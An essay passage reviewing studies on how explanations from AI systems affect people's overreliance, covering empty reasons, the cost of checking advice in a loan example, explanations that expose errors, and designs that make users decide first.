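A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which everyone in the queue could have said, 93% agreed. About as many, 94%, agreed when the person gave a real reason, that they were in a rush.

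When the person had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason no longer helped. 24% agreed with or without it, compared with 42% for the real reason. People may therefore examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, which would be encouraging for real court cases. Participants who only imagine a ruling have nothing at stake, so they may examine the reasons less carefully.

Explanations from software can also convince people just by being present, whatever they contain. Hunsicker and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues (2019) as evidence of this. They suspect it happened with their own bar charts, because the charts persuaded people despite contradicting the CVs.

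The fact-checking experiment shows that people can partly tell a real explanation from an empty one, though usefulness ratings understate the difference. The group that saw only a restatement of the verdict rated it 4.7 out of 7 for usefulness, while the groups that saw real explanations rated them 5.0 and 5.1. But people said they had used the restatement in only 34% of their decisions, compared with about 60% for the real explanations.

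### When checking is cheap

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to stop relying on post hoc explanations to build users' trust and to have experts verify AI outputs instead. The pooled evidence partly supports this position. But users also have to verify advice case by case, and a suitable explanation can make that easier.

A user who gets advice from an AI can accept it, use the explanation to check it, or do the task herself. Checking makes sense only if it takes less effort than doing the task and is likely to prevent a serious enough mistake. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check, and when they could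 earn more for a right answer.

Suppose a loan officer's time costs the bank $1 a minute and she needs 20 minutes to reassess an application. In one file out of 20, a mistyped income leads to a wrong refusal, which costs the bank $100 in lost business. Reassessing every file would save the bank $5 per file on average but cost it $20, so the officer might as well accept the model's score. If the explanation shows the income the model used next to the applicant's payslip, she can compare the two in a minute, which costs $1 and still saves $5 on average.

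A chart showing that income lowered the score by 17.5 points wouldn't have this effect, because the officer can't tell from the file what the right number would be. The bank's calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss from a wrong refusal. If it included that loss, more expensive checks would be worth making.

People seem to check more when checking takes less effort. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In their own experiment, with the documents on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The studies differed in other ways, so convenience may explain only part of the gap. Participants who got explanations opened fewer documents, which suggests an explanation can also make it easier to skip the check.

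### When the explanation exposes the error

In one quiz question, the teams had to find the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. A player who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see from the reasoning that the answer should be element 7, nitrogen. The confidence scores alone would have misled her, because the agent that answered correctly was only 87% confident.

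Gor and colleagues found that teams dropped wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. They couldn't show that the citations caused this, since agents that cite clues may also give better answers. But a causal effect is plausible because players could compare the citation with a question they had just heard.

Hunsicker's participants also had something to compare, but the charts made them less likely to correct the score, possibly because the comparison took more work. They had to look up each of five features in the CV and decide how much it should count for this job, whereas a quiz player only has to notice that 6 isn't halfway between 5 and 9. A bank might therefore do better to list the facts its model used than to chart their influence.

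### When people think first

Some systems make users do part of the work before they see the advice or its explanation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs, including one in which people had to make their own decision first. Spillner and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance more than just showing an explanation did, but people liked them less. Green and Chen (2019) also found that people and AI performed better together if the people decided first.

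But thinking first can make people stubborn. In Spillner and colleagues' own experiment, everyone decided first, and those who were wrong kept their answer about half the time when the system suggested the right one. The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it. Similarly, when one agent agreed with a wrong answer from one of the quiz teams, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

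Having an officer assess every application before she sees the model's score also takes up the 20 minutes the model was supposed to save her. The bank could require this only for a random sample of files and for scores just below the threshold, where a small error can change the outcome. For the rest, it could show her the applicant's documents and the facts the model used, and reveal the score only after she confirms that the two match.
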